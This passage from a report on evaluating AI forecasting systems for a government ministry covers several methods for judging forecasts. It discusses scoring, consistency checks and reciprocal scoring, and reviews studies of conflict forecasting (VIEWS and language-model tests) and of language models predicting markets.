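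A hundred outcomes may not be enough to distinguish superforecasters from ordinary people. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite ForecastBench scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for ordinary people, and detecting that gap of 0.025 would take about 220 questions. A hundred would be just enough to detect the gap of about 0.04 in the autumn 2026 scores. A hundred outcomes are also too few to rank the leading systems, and they provide little evidence about forecasts of rare events. If the true probability is 2%, a forecaster who gives 4% will match or beat one who gives 2% about 32% of the time over a hundred questions.

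With a thousand outcomes, the ministry can start to separate good forecasters from very good ones on common events. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* also calls for more than 1,000 hard questions. For the coup forecasts, the ministry would still have only about a 60% chance of telling a 2% probability from a 4% one with a thousand independent cases.

A supplier can now collect a thousand outcomes on short-range topics. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used AI to write and resolve 1,499 questions. People checked about 100 of them and found one recorded as "yes" that should have been "no". Errors at this rate hardly matter for common events, but they would raise the recorded frequency of coups with a 2% chance to about 3%. Forecasts of 2% and 4% would then get the same Brier score, and no number of outcomes could show which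 was right.

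## Testing forecasts whose outcomes arrive late or never

If the system forecasts that a peace agreement will hold for five years, the ministry cannot score that forecast until the five years are up, but it has to decide whether to fund the agreement before then. It can still run tests today that may expose a bad forecast, by comparing it with the system's other answers, other forecasters' views or events due sooner.

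### Consistency checks

A consistency check involves asking the system several logically related questions and looking for answers that cannot all be right. Suppose the system gives a 12% chance of a ceasefire by June and a 10% chance of one by September. Any ceasefire that starts by June has also started by September, so the September figure has to be at least as high as the June figure.

| Rule | What must hold | Answers that break it |
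|---|---|---|
| Complements | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | War 8%, no war 88% |
| Nested deadlines | The later deadline is at least as likely as the earlier one | Ceasefire by June 12%, by September 10% |
| "And" | Two events together are no likelier than the less likely of them | Coup 10%, war 8%, both 9% |
| "Or" | At least one of two events is no likelier than the sum of their chances | Coup 10%, war 8%, at least one 20% |
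| Conditionals | The chance of a coup, times the chance of war if there is a coup, equals the chance of both | Coup 10%, war if there is a coup 30%, both 6% |

If answers break a rule, at least one of them must be wrong. If the ministry changes both ceasefire forecasts to 11%, their combined Brier penalty falls whatever happens.

| What happens | Penalty for 12% and 10% | Penalty for 11% and 11% |
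|---|---|---|
| No ceasefire by September | 0.0244 | 0.0242 |
| Ceasefire between June and September | 0.8244 | 0.8042 |
| Ceasefire by June | 1.5844 | 1.5842 |

The corrected forecasts may still be far off. If the real chance of a ceasefire by September is 60%, a forecast of 11% is badly wrong even though it no longer breaks any rule. A system can also pass every check in the table while giving every war and coup almost no chance. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the extreme case of a perfectly consistent forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

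Consistency may still be a sign of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) automatically tests AI forecasters against ten consistency rules. A language model wrote sets of related questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately. The paper measures inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, 48% of those on "or" and 24% of those on "and". These rates are a poor guide to current systems because o1-mini is a 2024 model.

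The team then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on resolved questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionals | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Complements | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

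A ministry with time for only one kind of check should therefore use conditionals. But the study covered few models, and stronger models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The correlations also compare whole systems, so they cannot show whether a particular forecast about the peace agreement is right.

Paleka's team wrote a program that put related questions to a small OpenAI model and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Training for accuracy may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites research in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions also made it more consistent, although the developers had not aimed for consistency. The ministry should ask whether the supplier adjusts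 answers for consistency, because a good result on these checks would then be much weaker evidence of accuracy.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, most of them released in 2026, on 14 related questions about a share's return the next day. They scored each set of answers by the smallest correction that would make it consistent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any one probability. The two ceasefire forecasts would score one percentage point. The models' average scores ranged from 0.2 to 20 points. More consistent models again tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

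Further experiments on one of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, suggest how to run the check. When the model saw all 14 questions together, its inconsistency almost vanished, so the ministry should ask each question in a separate session. Repeating the same question would reveal little of the inconsistency, because 95% of the answers were identical across five runs. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised inconsistency as much as tenfold. The most harmful included a user's optimism about the share and gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, so officials should keep their own hunches out of the prompt.

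The same check can be applied to forecasts at any horizon. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, the average inconsistency was 0.7 to 0.8 points, more than three times the next-day level. It was no worse at ten years than at two, but accuracy could still have fallen a lot between those horizons.

### Reciprocal scoring

An organiser can also score skilled forecasters against each other. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides people with strong track records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. This is a form of peer prediction, which compares people's answers with each other instead of with the outcome.

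Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why scoring forecasters on how closely they predict another team's answer should encourage honest forecasts. If a forecaster cannot talk to the other team but knows that its members are able and hard-working, she has no better guide to their answer than her own careful estimate. The argument assumes that each person has independent information that is right on average.

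The method can also reward laziness. If all the forecasters answer "zero" when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they all score well. The organiser can prevent this by including forecasters whom the others know to be diligent. A forecaster who has read an obscure local-language report may also ignore it, expecting the other team to have missed it. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

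Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities due within a month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win the same prizes by lottery. The typical error was almost the same in the first two groups (p = 0.40), and both did significantly better than the lottery group. When the team scored the full range of values people gave, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03). So the method got people to make an effort with little loss of accuracy, at least on short-range questions.

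The researchers then used the method on a question that nobody could ever score. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many US deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 total deaths in 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 in 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by late September. The teams could agree about which policies would help most and still share a large error about how many people would die.

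Shared errors are a much bigger problem when the forecasters are similar AI models. Suppose the real chance of civil war is 20%, and three language models trained on much the same text all underestimate it, while a human analyst with independent information gives an estimate close to 20%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Median of the other three | Distance from that median | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
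| Model A | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 13 points |
| Model B | 8% | 9% | 1 point | 12 points |
| Model C | 9% | 8% | 1 point | 11 points |
| Analyst | 19% | 8% | 11 points | 1 point |

Reciprocal scoring would reward the three models and penalise the only good forecast. It measures how much forecasts differ from each other, so an error they all share has no effect on the scores. Forecasts from copies of one model would match almost perfectly whether they were right or wrong. Forecasts from different models would match less closely, but Spiro found that they also share many errors.

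The ministry could instead score the AI system against a panel of proven human forecasters who have not seen its answers. That would expose some mistakes that the models share, but it would also lower the system's score when its forecasts were better than the panel's. The ministry should therefore treat a large disagreement as a reason to compare the evidence on both sides.

### Early indicators

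Another approach is to split a question about the distant future into questions that can be answered within a year. For a peace agreement that should last ten years, these might include whether most fighters hand in their weapons by December, whether local elections take place on time and whether either side attacks the other's bases.

A good indicator is an event whose outcome would change the long-range forecast. Suppose the system gives the agreement a 60% chance of lasting ten years. The ministry can ask it for the chance of each event, and for the chance that the agreement lasts if the event does or does not happen.

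| Event due within a year | Chance of the event | Agreement lasts, if it happens | Agreement lasts, if it does not | Average change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most fighters hand in their weapons | 50% | 80% | 40% | 20 points |
| Donors hold their planned conference | 90% | 61% | 51% | 1.8 points |

Each row is consistent with the original forecast, since 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% and 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 51% = 60%. Disarmament is a much better indicator, because the ministry will learn little from whether the conference takes place.

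The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea to study a disagreement about AI. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. Together, the participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

After a year, the ministry can score the 50% forecast for disarmament and the forecasts for other indicators. It still cannot test the 80% and 40% figures, which depend on how much disarmament matters to a lasting peace. A system could forecast every indicator well and still misjudge how much disarmament matters.

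The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best evidence on whether near-term results can settle long-range disputes. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI over periods from a few years to the end of the century. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

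By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress AI then made on four benchmarks, and specialists gave it a 24.6% chance. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, such as how far the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall.

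Forecasters' short-range accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each risk by 2100, so the results gave no reason to trust the pessimists more than the optimists, or the reverse. Nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts were right, so this does not show that short-range skill is useless over long periods. Differences in skill may also have been hard to detect with so few questions, many of them about slow trends. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

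If the system forecasts the indicators well, the ministry has reason to trust its next set of one-year forecasts, but much less reason to trust its ten-year forecast. Bad results should lower the ministry's confidence in both.

### Human forecasts scored after 25 years

Direct evidence on long-range forecasting is rare because someone has to record precise forecasts and then wait. Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the probability that particular borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. After the last of these periods ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

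| Topic and horizon | How often change happened | Brier score for always giving that base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
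| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Even at 25 years, forecasts by specialists in nuclear proliferation had half the error of the base rate. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes were no better than other well-informed people, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly better than the base rate. The base rates benefited from hindsight, since nobody in 1997 knew how often borders would change.

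Some long-range political forecasting is possible, but its accuracy depends heavily on the topic. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear programmes follow better understood principles than secession does. They also stress that they chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. All the successful forecasts about nuclear weapons concern three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which held their tests in the same year. This is a very small sample by the standards of short-range forecasting.

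The ranking of the forecasters also depended on whether nuclear weapons were used in combat. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the risk of this happening within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because it did not happen. If it had, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

The study also used a consistency check that suits long-range risks. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, then

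risk over T years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^T

A yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63% over a century, and the ministry's 8% compounds to 34% over five years. The forecasters tended to raise their longer-range figures too little, though the proliferation specialists, who were also the most accurate on that topic, came closest to the formula. An AI forecaster that gives civil war an 8% chance within one year and 10% within five breaks no rule of probability, but its answers imply that a country that gets through the first year faces only about a 2% risk over the next four. The supplier should be able to explain why the risk would fall so quickly.

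### The missing record for language models

No language model has a record like this. ForecastBench and Metaculus's AI tournaments are too young to score even a three-year forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used questions with up to eight horizons, but for questions based on public data series, only the answers at 7, 30 and 90 days were available in time for the study.

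Recent attempts to measure how accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead cover short periods or narrow subjects, and their results conflict. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on numerical series. At short horizons, both models, given only a series' past values, beat a simple rule that repeats the last seasonal pattern. They lost that advantage at longer horizons, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 7.1% worse than the rule at medium horizons and 4.9% worse at long ones. Information about what affected each series greatly improved the forecasts, but it helped less as the horizon grew.

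*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets at different times before events resolved. Both became more accurate as the event approached, but several leading models beat the market when the event was still far off. This may reflect thin early trading as much as the models' forecasting skill. Neither study can show how quickly the accuracy of civil war forecasts falls over five or ten years.

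Language models trained only on historical text might eventually help with part of this problem. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model only on text from before 1913. In principle, researchers could ask such a model to forecast the following 25 years and score the forecasts immediately, with less risk of leaked answers than in an ordinary backtest. The team tested the model's language understanding and whether its knowledge stopped at the cutoff date, but did not test its forecasts.

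Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and put them to GPT-4o in 2024. In 2028, researchers will be able to check these somewhat longer-range forecasts against outcomes and compare their accuracy with their consistency, although GPT-4o will be long out of date.

The ministry can still start its own record now by saving the system's dated forecasts for one, five and ten years ahead, along with the model version and the reasons given. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that many old forecasts are too vague to score, and that others depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more. The ministry should therefore word its questions precisely and name a second source for a figure such as battle deaths in 2036, in case the first has stopped publishing.

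## Forecasting armed conflict

Statistical systems were forecasting wars before language models could. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the best-known one, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Every month it publishes new free forecasts for up to three years ahead. For a ministry, an AI forecaster is worth paying for only if it adds something to forecasts like these.

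### What VIEWS predicts and who uses it

VIEWS predicts how many people will die each month in state-based conflict, which is fighting in which at least one side is a government. It does not cover massacres of civilians or fighting between gangs. It makes forecasts for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. The system combines the results of machine-learning models trained on data about past conflict deaths, the economy, the climate, geography and political institutions.

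For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025). All three forecasts were far below the deaths already recorded in 2025, about 59,600, 14,000 and 7,200 respectively. One reason is that each forecast averages many possible futures, including some in which the war ends, so an aid agency preparing for continued fighting needs a higher estimate.

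The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is also working on a way to release money automatically when the forecasts point to a conflict that could cause a food crisis. But governments rarely tell PRIO how they use the forecasts, and it has "no means to ascertain" which decisions the forecasts affect. Wide use is therefore no evidence that the forecasts improve decisions.

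ReliefWeb reports that VIEWS identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Large wars often last for years, so repeating the previous year's list might have done about as well. The ten countries listed for 2026 did not include Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The forecast may still have been reasonable, because a small chance of a very large war can produce a low average number of deaths. But foreign ministries particularly want advance warning of new wars like this one.

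### Why past violence predicts well and new wars are hard

Wars tend to continue, return to the same places and spread to neighbouring areas, so last year's deaths are a good guide to this year's. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting contest with 13 teams and shows how well a forecaster can do using only past deaths. The paper scores four simple rules on every country for each month from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the previous year.

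The contest's main score compares the whole range of death tolls a forecaster considers possible with the actual toll. Lower scores are better, and if the forecast is a single number, the score is how far that number is from the actual toll. The second score depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to the band containing the actual toll, such as 11 to 25 deaths.

| Rule for each country | Main score, 2018–2023 | Main score, 2022 only | Second score, 2018–2023 |
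|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 56.8 | 121.0 | 1.59 |
| The same toll as in the latest month | 158.2 | 131.0 | 1.14 |
| Any of the country's last 12 monthly tolls | 49.4 | 124.0 | 0.65 |
| Any monthly toll from any country in the last 20 years | 56.2 | 120.3 | 1.14 |

Forecasts based on the country's own last 12 months did best overall, by a wide margin on the second score. A single month is a much poorer guide. The second rule did worst because it repeated the death tolls of October 2022 throughout 2023, when the average toll was far lower.

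In 2022, however, the forecast based on recent history did slightly worse on the main score than a forecast of no deaths anywhere. Russia invaded Ukraine that year, and nothing in Ukraine's previous 12 months pointed to deaths on that scale. Ethiopia and Ukraine together account for nine of the no-deaths forecast's ten largest misses. The main score therefore depends heavily on a few very large wars, which is a reason to look at the second score too.

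More complicated models have the same weakness. In an earlier VIEWS contest to forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths, most entries did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Hegre and colleagues say that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of fighting in peaceful places. The models have few examples to learn from, since 87% of country-months have no conflict deaths. Tension can also build for a long time before fighting starts. Some teams try to detect that tension. One entry in the newer contest added 15 topics from a large news archive to the record of past violence.

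Relying on past violence can also lead to false alarms where fighting has died down. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. It forecast more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival model forecast 8 such squares. The example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often VIEWS makes this mistake.

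A forecasting system can score well overall and still be unable to forecast new wars. Suppose 15 of 100 countries are at war this year. Next year 13 of those wars continue, 2 end, and 2 of the 85 peaceful countries go to war. A rule that predicts no change from this year is right about 96 countries and has an area under the curve of 0.92, which most buyers would consider excellent. Yet it misses both new wars, and among the 85 peaceful countries it does no better than chance. The ministry should therefore ask for a separate score on countries that were at peace when the system made its forecast. Because new wars are rare, that score will rest on very few events, and evidence will take a long time to accumulate.

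An average death toll is also a poor way to express the risk of a new war. An average toll of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths, or a 1% chance of 120. Only the second might justify moving staff, so the ministry needs the probability of a large toll as well as the average.

### Two language models in 22 countries

Language models might help forecast new wars because they can use reports of speeches, rumours and troop movements, which death counts leave out. The most detailed test so far had discouraging results, but it used old models and gave them very little information.

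*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns several measurements into a probability. Each forecast whether deaths over the next 30 days would rise above 130% of their recent level in each of 22 countries. The test used 660 held-out cases from the most recent 40% of each country's record, of which 132 were escalations. The language models received only the country's name and the dates. The regression used eleven measures of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether the last two weeks were worse than the two before, and was not given the country's identity.

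Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which combines two questions. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of escalations that the forecaster caught. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Predicting escalation every time takes no skill, but it would score an F1 of 0.333 here, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, because a fifth of the cases were escalations. The alarm counts below follow from the precision and recall that Nemkova reports.

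| Forecaster | Alarms in 660 cases | Escalations caught, of 132 | Share of alarms that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts escalation | 660 | 132 | 20% | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | about 256 | 78 | 30% | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 456 | 110 | 24% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | about 275 | 68 | 25% | 0.333 |

The regression did best, but even its alarms were wrong about 70% of the time. GPT-4o's alarms were right 25% of the time, slightly better than the 20% expected from random alarms, but its F1 only matched that of a forecaster who always predicts escalation. F1 favors forecasters who constantly raise the alarm, so a ministry that has to pay for each response should also look at the number of alarms.

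The models' errors varied with news coverage. Nemkova measured coverage by dividing the number of English-language news articles about each country by the number of violent events and protests there. The ratio ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. In the seven countries with the least coverage, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. In the four with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed the five escalations that occurred.

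Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and that uneven news coverage in their training data is the likely cause. The first conclusion is well supported. If a model gives the same answer for Somalia every month, a ministry cannot use it to detect when conditions there are getting worse.

The evidence for the second half is much weaker. Llama also predicted escalation in every case for Ukraine, Sudan and Haiti, which get moderate coverage, and in all 30 cases for Israel, which gets the most. Its answers seem to depend on whether a country is known for violence, regardless of how much coverage it gets. The group with the most coverage is also unusual because it includes Belarus and Poland, which had no escalations, so "no" was always the right answer there. GPT-4o's worst failures were arguably in Ethiopia and Lebanon, where it missed all 19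 escalations.

Nemkova then gave both models the number of violent events and protests in each of three earlier months. Llama's F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168, both well below the score for predicting escalation every time. The counts helped only in the group with the most coverage, where GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations. More information can evidently make a forecast worse. The comparison with the regression is not quite fair, because the regression had death tolls and more recent figures, while the models had event counts from the three earlier months.

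Both models date from 2024, and neither could search for news or see examples. The results are therefore little evidence of how well an AI forecaster of late 2026 would do if it read local reports before answering. They do suggest an easy way to check a new system, which is to ask it about the same country at several different times and see whether its answer changes when the level of violence does.

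### Newer models in the 2026 Middle East war

Tests of 2026 models on conflict are still scarce. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The study used 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, the models received up to about 120,000 tokens of earlier news. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised its course.

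The study's score is 1 minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.50.

| Subject | Average score of the five models |
|---|---|
| Energy, shipping and prices | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war and first retaliation | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of attack | 0.67 |
| Leadership and political signals | 0.67 |

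The models scored highest (0.85) on questions about gas prices, shortages and alternative suppliers after Qatar halted its gas production. They scored lowest (0.55) on whether more countries would join the war or send in ground troops when nine were already involved. Claude scored 0.35 on that set, worse than if it had answered 50% each time. Economic consequences follow fairly regular steps, while a government's decision to enter a war depends on a few people who may be trying to mislead everyone.

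The models' written answers show where their forecasts went wrong. On the eve of the first strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude argued that the American build-up had become too large to reverse. Gemini overestimated the chance that Britain would join the war, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it. The models also expected the fighting to end fairly quickly at first, but lengthened their timelines as the war spread.

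These scores need to be interpreted with great care. Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says so will score 0.58 on average, while one who claims to be certain will score 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, but its forecasts may only have been more cautious than the others'. Many questions were about what "could" happen or was "likely", and the team counted an event as not having happened if it had not occurred by the time of writing, sometimes little more than a week later. The team treats the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning. All 42 questions also concern one crisis, so they provide much less evidence than 42 independent tests would.

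This was also a weak test of early warning, because the first question came a day before the strikes, when the American build-up was already front-page news. By the last question, the team had collected 1,787 articles, far more than a ministry will find about a small partner country it is worried about.

### Combining language models with conflict data

A supplier could also give a language model the statistics and have it combine them with information from its training. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested this on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The model, again Llama-3.3-70B, received conflict statistics, economic indicators and the scores of two machine-learning models, and had to predict whether deaths would rise by more than 30% over the next two weeks.

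With a single prompt, the model's F1 was 0.278. Asking it to reflect on its answer made little difference (0.296). The best version first had the model name the main problem with the evidence, such as conflicting sources, and then gave it a matching instruction, such as comparing those sources one by one. This raised F1 to 0.379 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.020 to 0.185). In 12 countries that the researchers had not used before, the same method scored 0.280 and the single prompt scored 0.260, which was not a significant difference.

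The improvement looks small next to simple baselines. Escalations made up 21% of the 310 cases, so predicting escalation every time would have given an F1 of 0.347. The single prompt did worse than that, and the best version only slightly better. After recalibration, the models' stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166 in every version, about the same as the 0.166 from a constant forecast of 21%. The language model was reading the answers of the two machine-learning models, so a buyer would also want to know how those two did without it.

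Averaging statistical forecasts with those of language models may work better than asking a language model to interpret the data. On the 72 questions about conflict data that Tiwari and colleagues tested, a statistical forecast alone had a Brier score of 0.155, and adding the independent forecasts of four language models lowered it to 0.149. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement, −0.001 to 0.012, just includes zero. The result is tentative but worth testing with newer models that can search. No published study appears to have compared a current AI forecaster with VIEWS on the outbreak of new wars.

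### When a good warning looks like a false alarm

If the ministry acts on the forecasts, even a large comparison could mislead it, because a warning that leads to successful mediation will look like a false alarm in the records.

In the earlier example of 100 fragile countries, a useful forecaster gave 20 of them a 30% chance of civil war and the rest 2.5%. Without any action, 6 of the 20 would go to war, as would 2 of the other 80. Suppose the ministry sends mediators to all 20, who prevent half of the wars there.

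| | Nobody acts | Mediation prevents 3 wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wars among the 20 countries rated at 30% | 6 | 3 |
| Brier score of the useful forecaster | 0.0615 | 0.0495 |
| Brier score for giving every country 8% | 0.0736 | 0.0484 |

The forecaster whose warnings saved three countries from war now scores worse than one that cannot tell the countries apart. If the supplier retrained the system on these results, it would learn that the warning signs in those 20 countries are less dangerous than they are, and its next forecasts would be too low. If the ministry then cut back on mediation, the wars that mediation had prevented would break out.

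A supplier can use the same problem to excuse almost any false alarm, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the mediators. To limit both dangers, the ministry should get two probabilities in writing before it acts, one if it does nothing new and one if it carries out its plan, and then record what it did and when. Countries where nobody acted give a cleaner test of the first probability, but they are not a fair sample because governments tend to act where the danger looks greatest.

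How serious this is depends on what the ministry does with a warning. Storing food or moving staff to safety reduces the harm from a war without much changing the chance that it breaks out, so those forecasts can still be scored normally. Hegre and colleagues consider reducing harm a more realistic use of early warnings than preventing war. Other governments may also have acted on the forecasts that VIEWS publishes openly, and PRIO usually has no way of knowing whether they did.

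### Baselines that a conflict forecaster must beat

A supplier's score on conflict means little until the ministry has compared it with what it could get for free on the same questions.

| Baseline | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Always peace, or always escalation | A score that comes from the rarity of the event or from constant alarms |
| The country's last 12 months | A system that only repeats recent violence |
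| A regression on recent deaths and their trend | A system that reacts to a country's reputation and misses changes within it |
| The rate of new wars among similar countries at peace | A system that cannot tell which peaceful countries are in danger |
| The VIEWS forecast from the same date | A system that adds nothing to existing models |

The first three are enough for a country already at war, where the ministry mostly needs to know whether the next few months will be better or worse. For the civil war question, the last two matter most. VIEWS gives expected deaths and the AI forecaster gives a probability, so their Brier scores are not directly comparable. The ministry can instead rank the peaceful countries by each forecast and compare the areas under the curve, which depend only on the order. It can also count how many of the later wars broke out in the top 20 countries on each list.

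## Forecasting markets and the economy

Markets provide far more outcomes for testing forecasts than conflicts do. A system that forecasts 500 share prices a day produces more resolved forecasts in a month than a ministry watching 50 countries for civil war would get in a century. Developers can use this feedback to find a system's mistakes, but it doesn't make prices much easier to predict.

If public news implies that a share trading at $100 will be worth $110 next week, investors who understand the news will buy until the price is close to $110, so the rise will be over before next week. Known patterns disappear in the same way. If shares reliably rose on Fridays, traders would buy on Thursdays, and the rise would move to Thursday and then earlier still. Investors can still expect some reward for taking risks, and they may find small mispricings, but exploiting those costs money.

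Questions about markets and the economy fall into three groups, each with its own benchmark.

| Task | Example | What the forecast has to beat | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset returns | Will this share do better than the market next month? | Holding the whole market, after costs | Prices already reflect public news |
| Policy rates, which central banks set | Will the Federal Reserve cut rates in September? | The odds implied by futures, which are contracts on later interest rates | There are few meetings, and many have an obvious outcome |
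| Macroeconomic figures | What was last month's inflation rate? | The median forecast of professional economists | Professionals read the same data |

ForecastBench's overall score mixes economic and stock market forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its dataset questions draw on FRED, a database of economic statistics, and Yahoo Finance. If an AI system matches superforecasters at predicting whether a share price will rise, that may only be because neither can do much better than a coin flip.

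### Language models and share prices

Researchers started using language models to predict share prices soon after ChatGPT's release. In a well-known 2023 study, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang used ChatGPT's reading of news headlines to predict returns. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the *Journal of Financial Economics* is due to publish the study. In *The New Quant*, Fu (2025) reviewed more than fifty studies and found evidence that language models can predict returns in some settings, but the studies did not consistently prevent data leakage or report trading costs.

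Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that GPT-4o could recall the exact level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on some dates before its October 2023 cutoff. They also told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 98% of the time for quarters after 2010 but before its real cutoff, and only 40% of the time for quarters after that cutoff. The 40% covers only a few quarters, so it doesn't show that the model is worse than a coin flip. The 98% isn't evidence of forecasting skill, because the model could have remembered the growth figures.

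*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found similar recall in a newer model. GPT-5.6 Luna received no data and had to guess whether individual shares had risen or fallen over 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction.

Wang then tested trading agents, systems that let a language model decide what to buy and sell. Six models traded shares in 56 large US companies during the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. Across 91 runs, the models made a decision every five trading days and saw only headlines published before the market closed.

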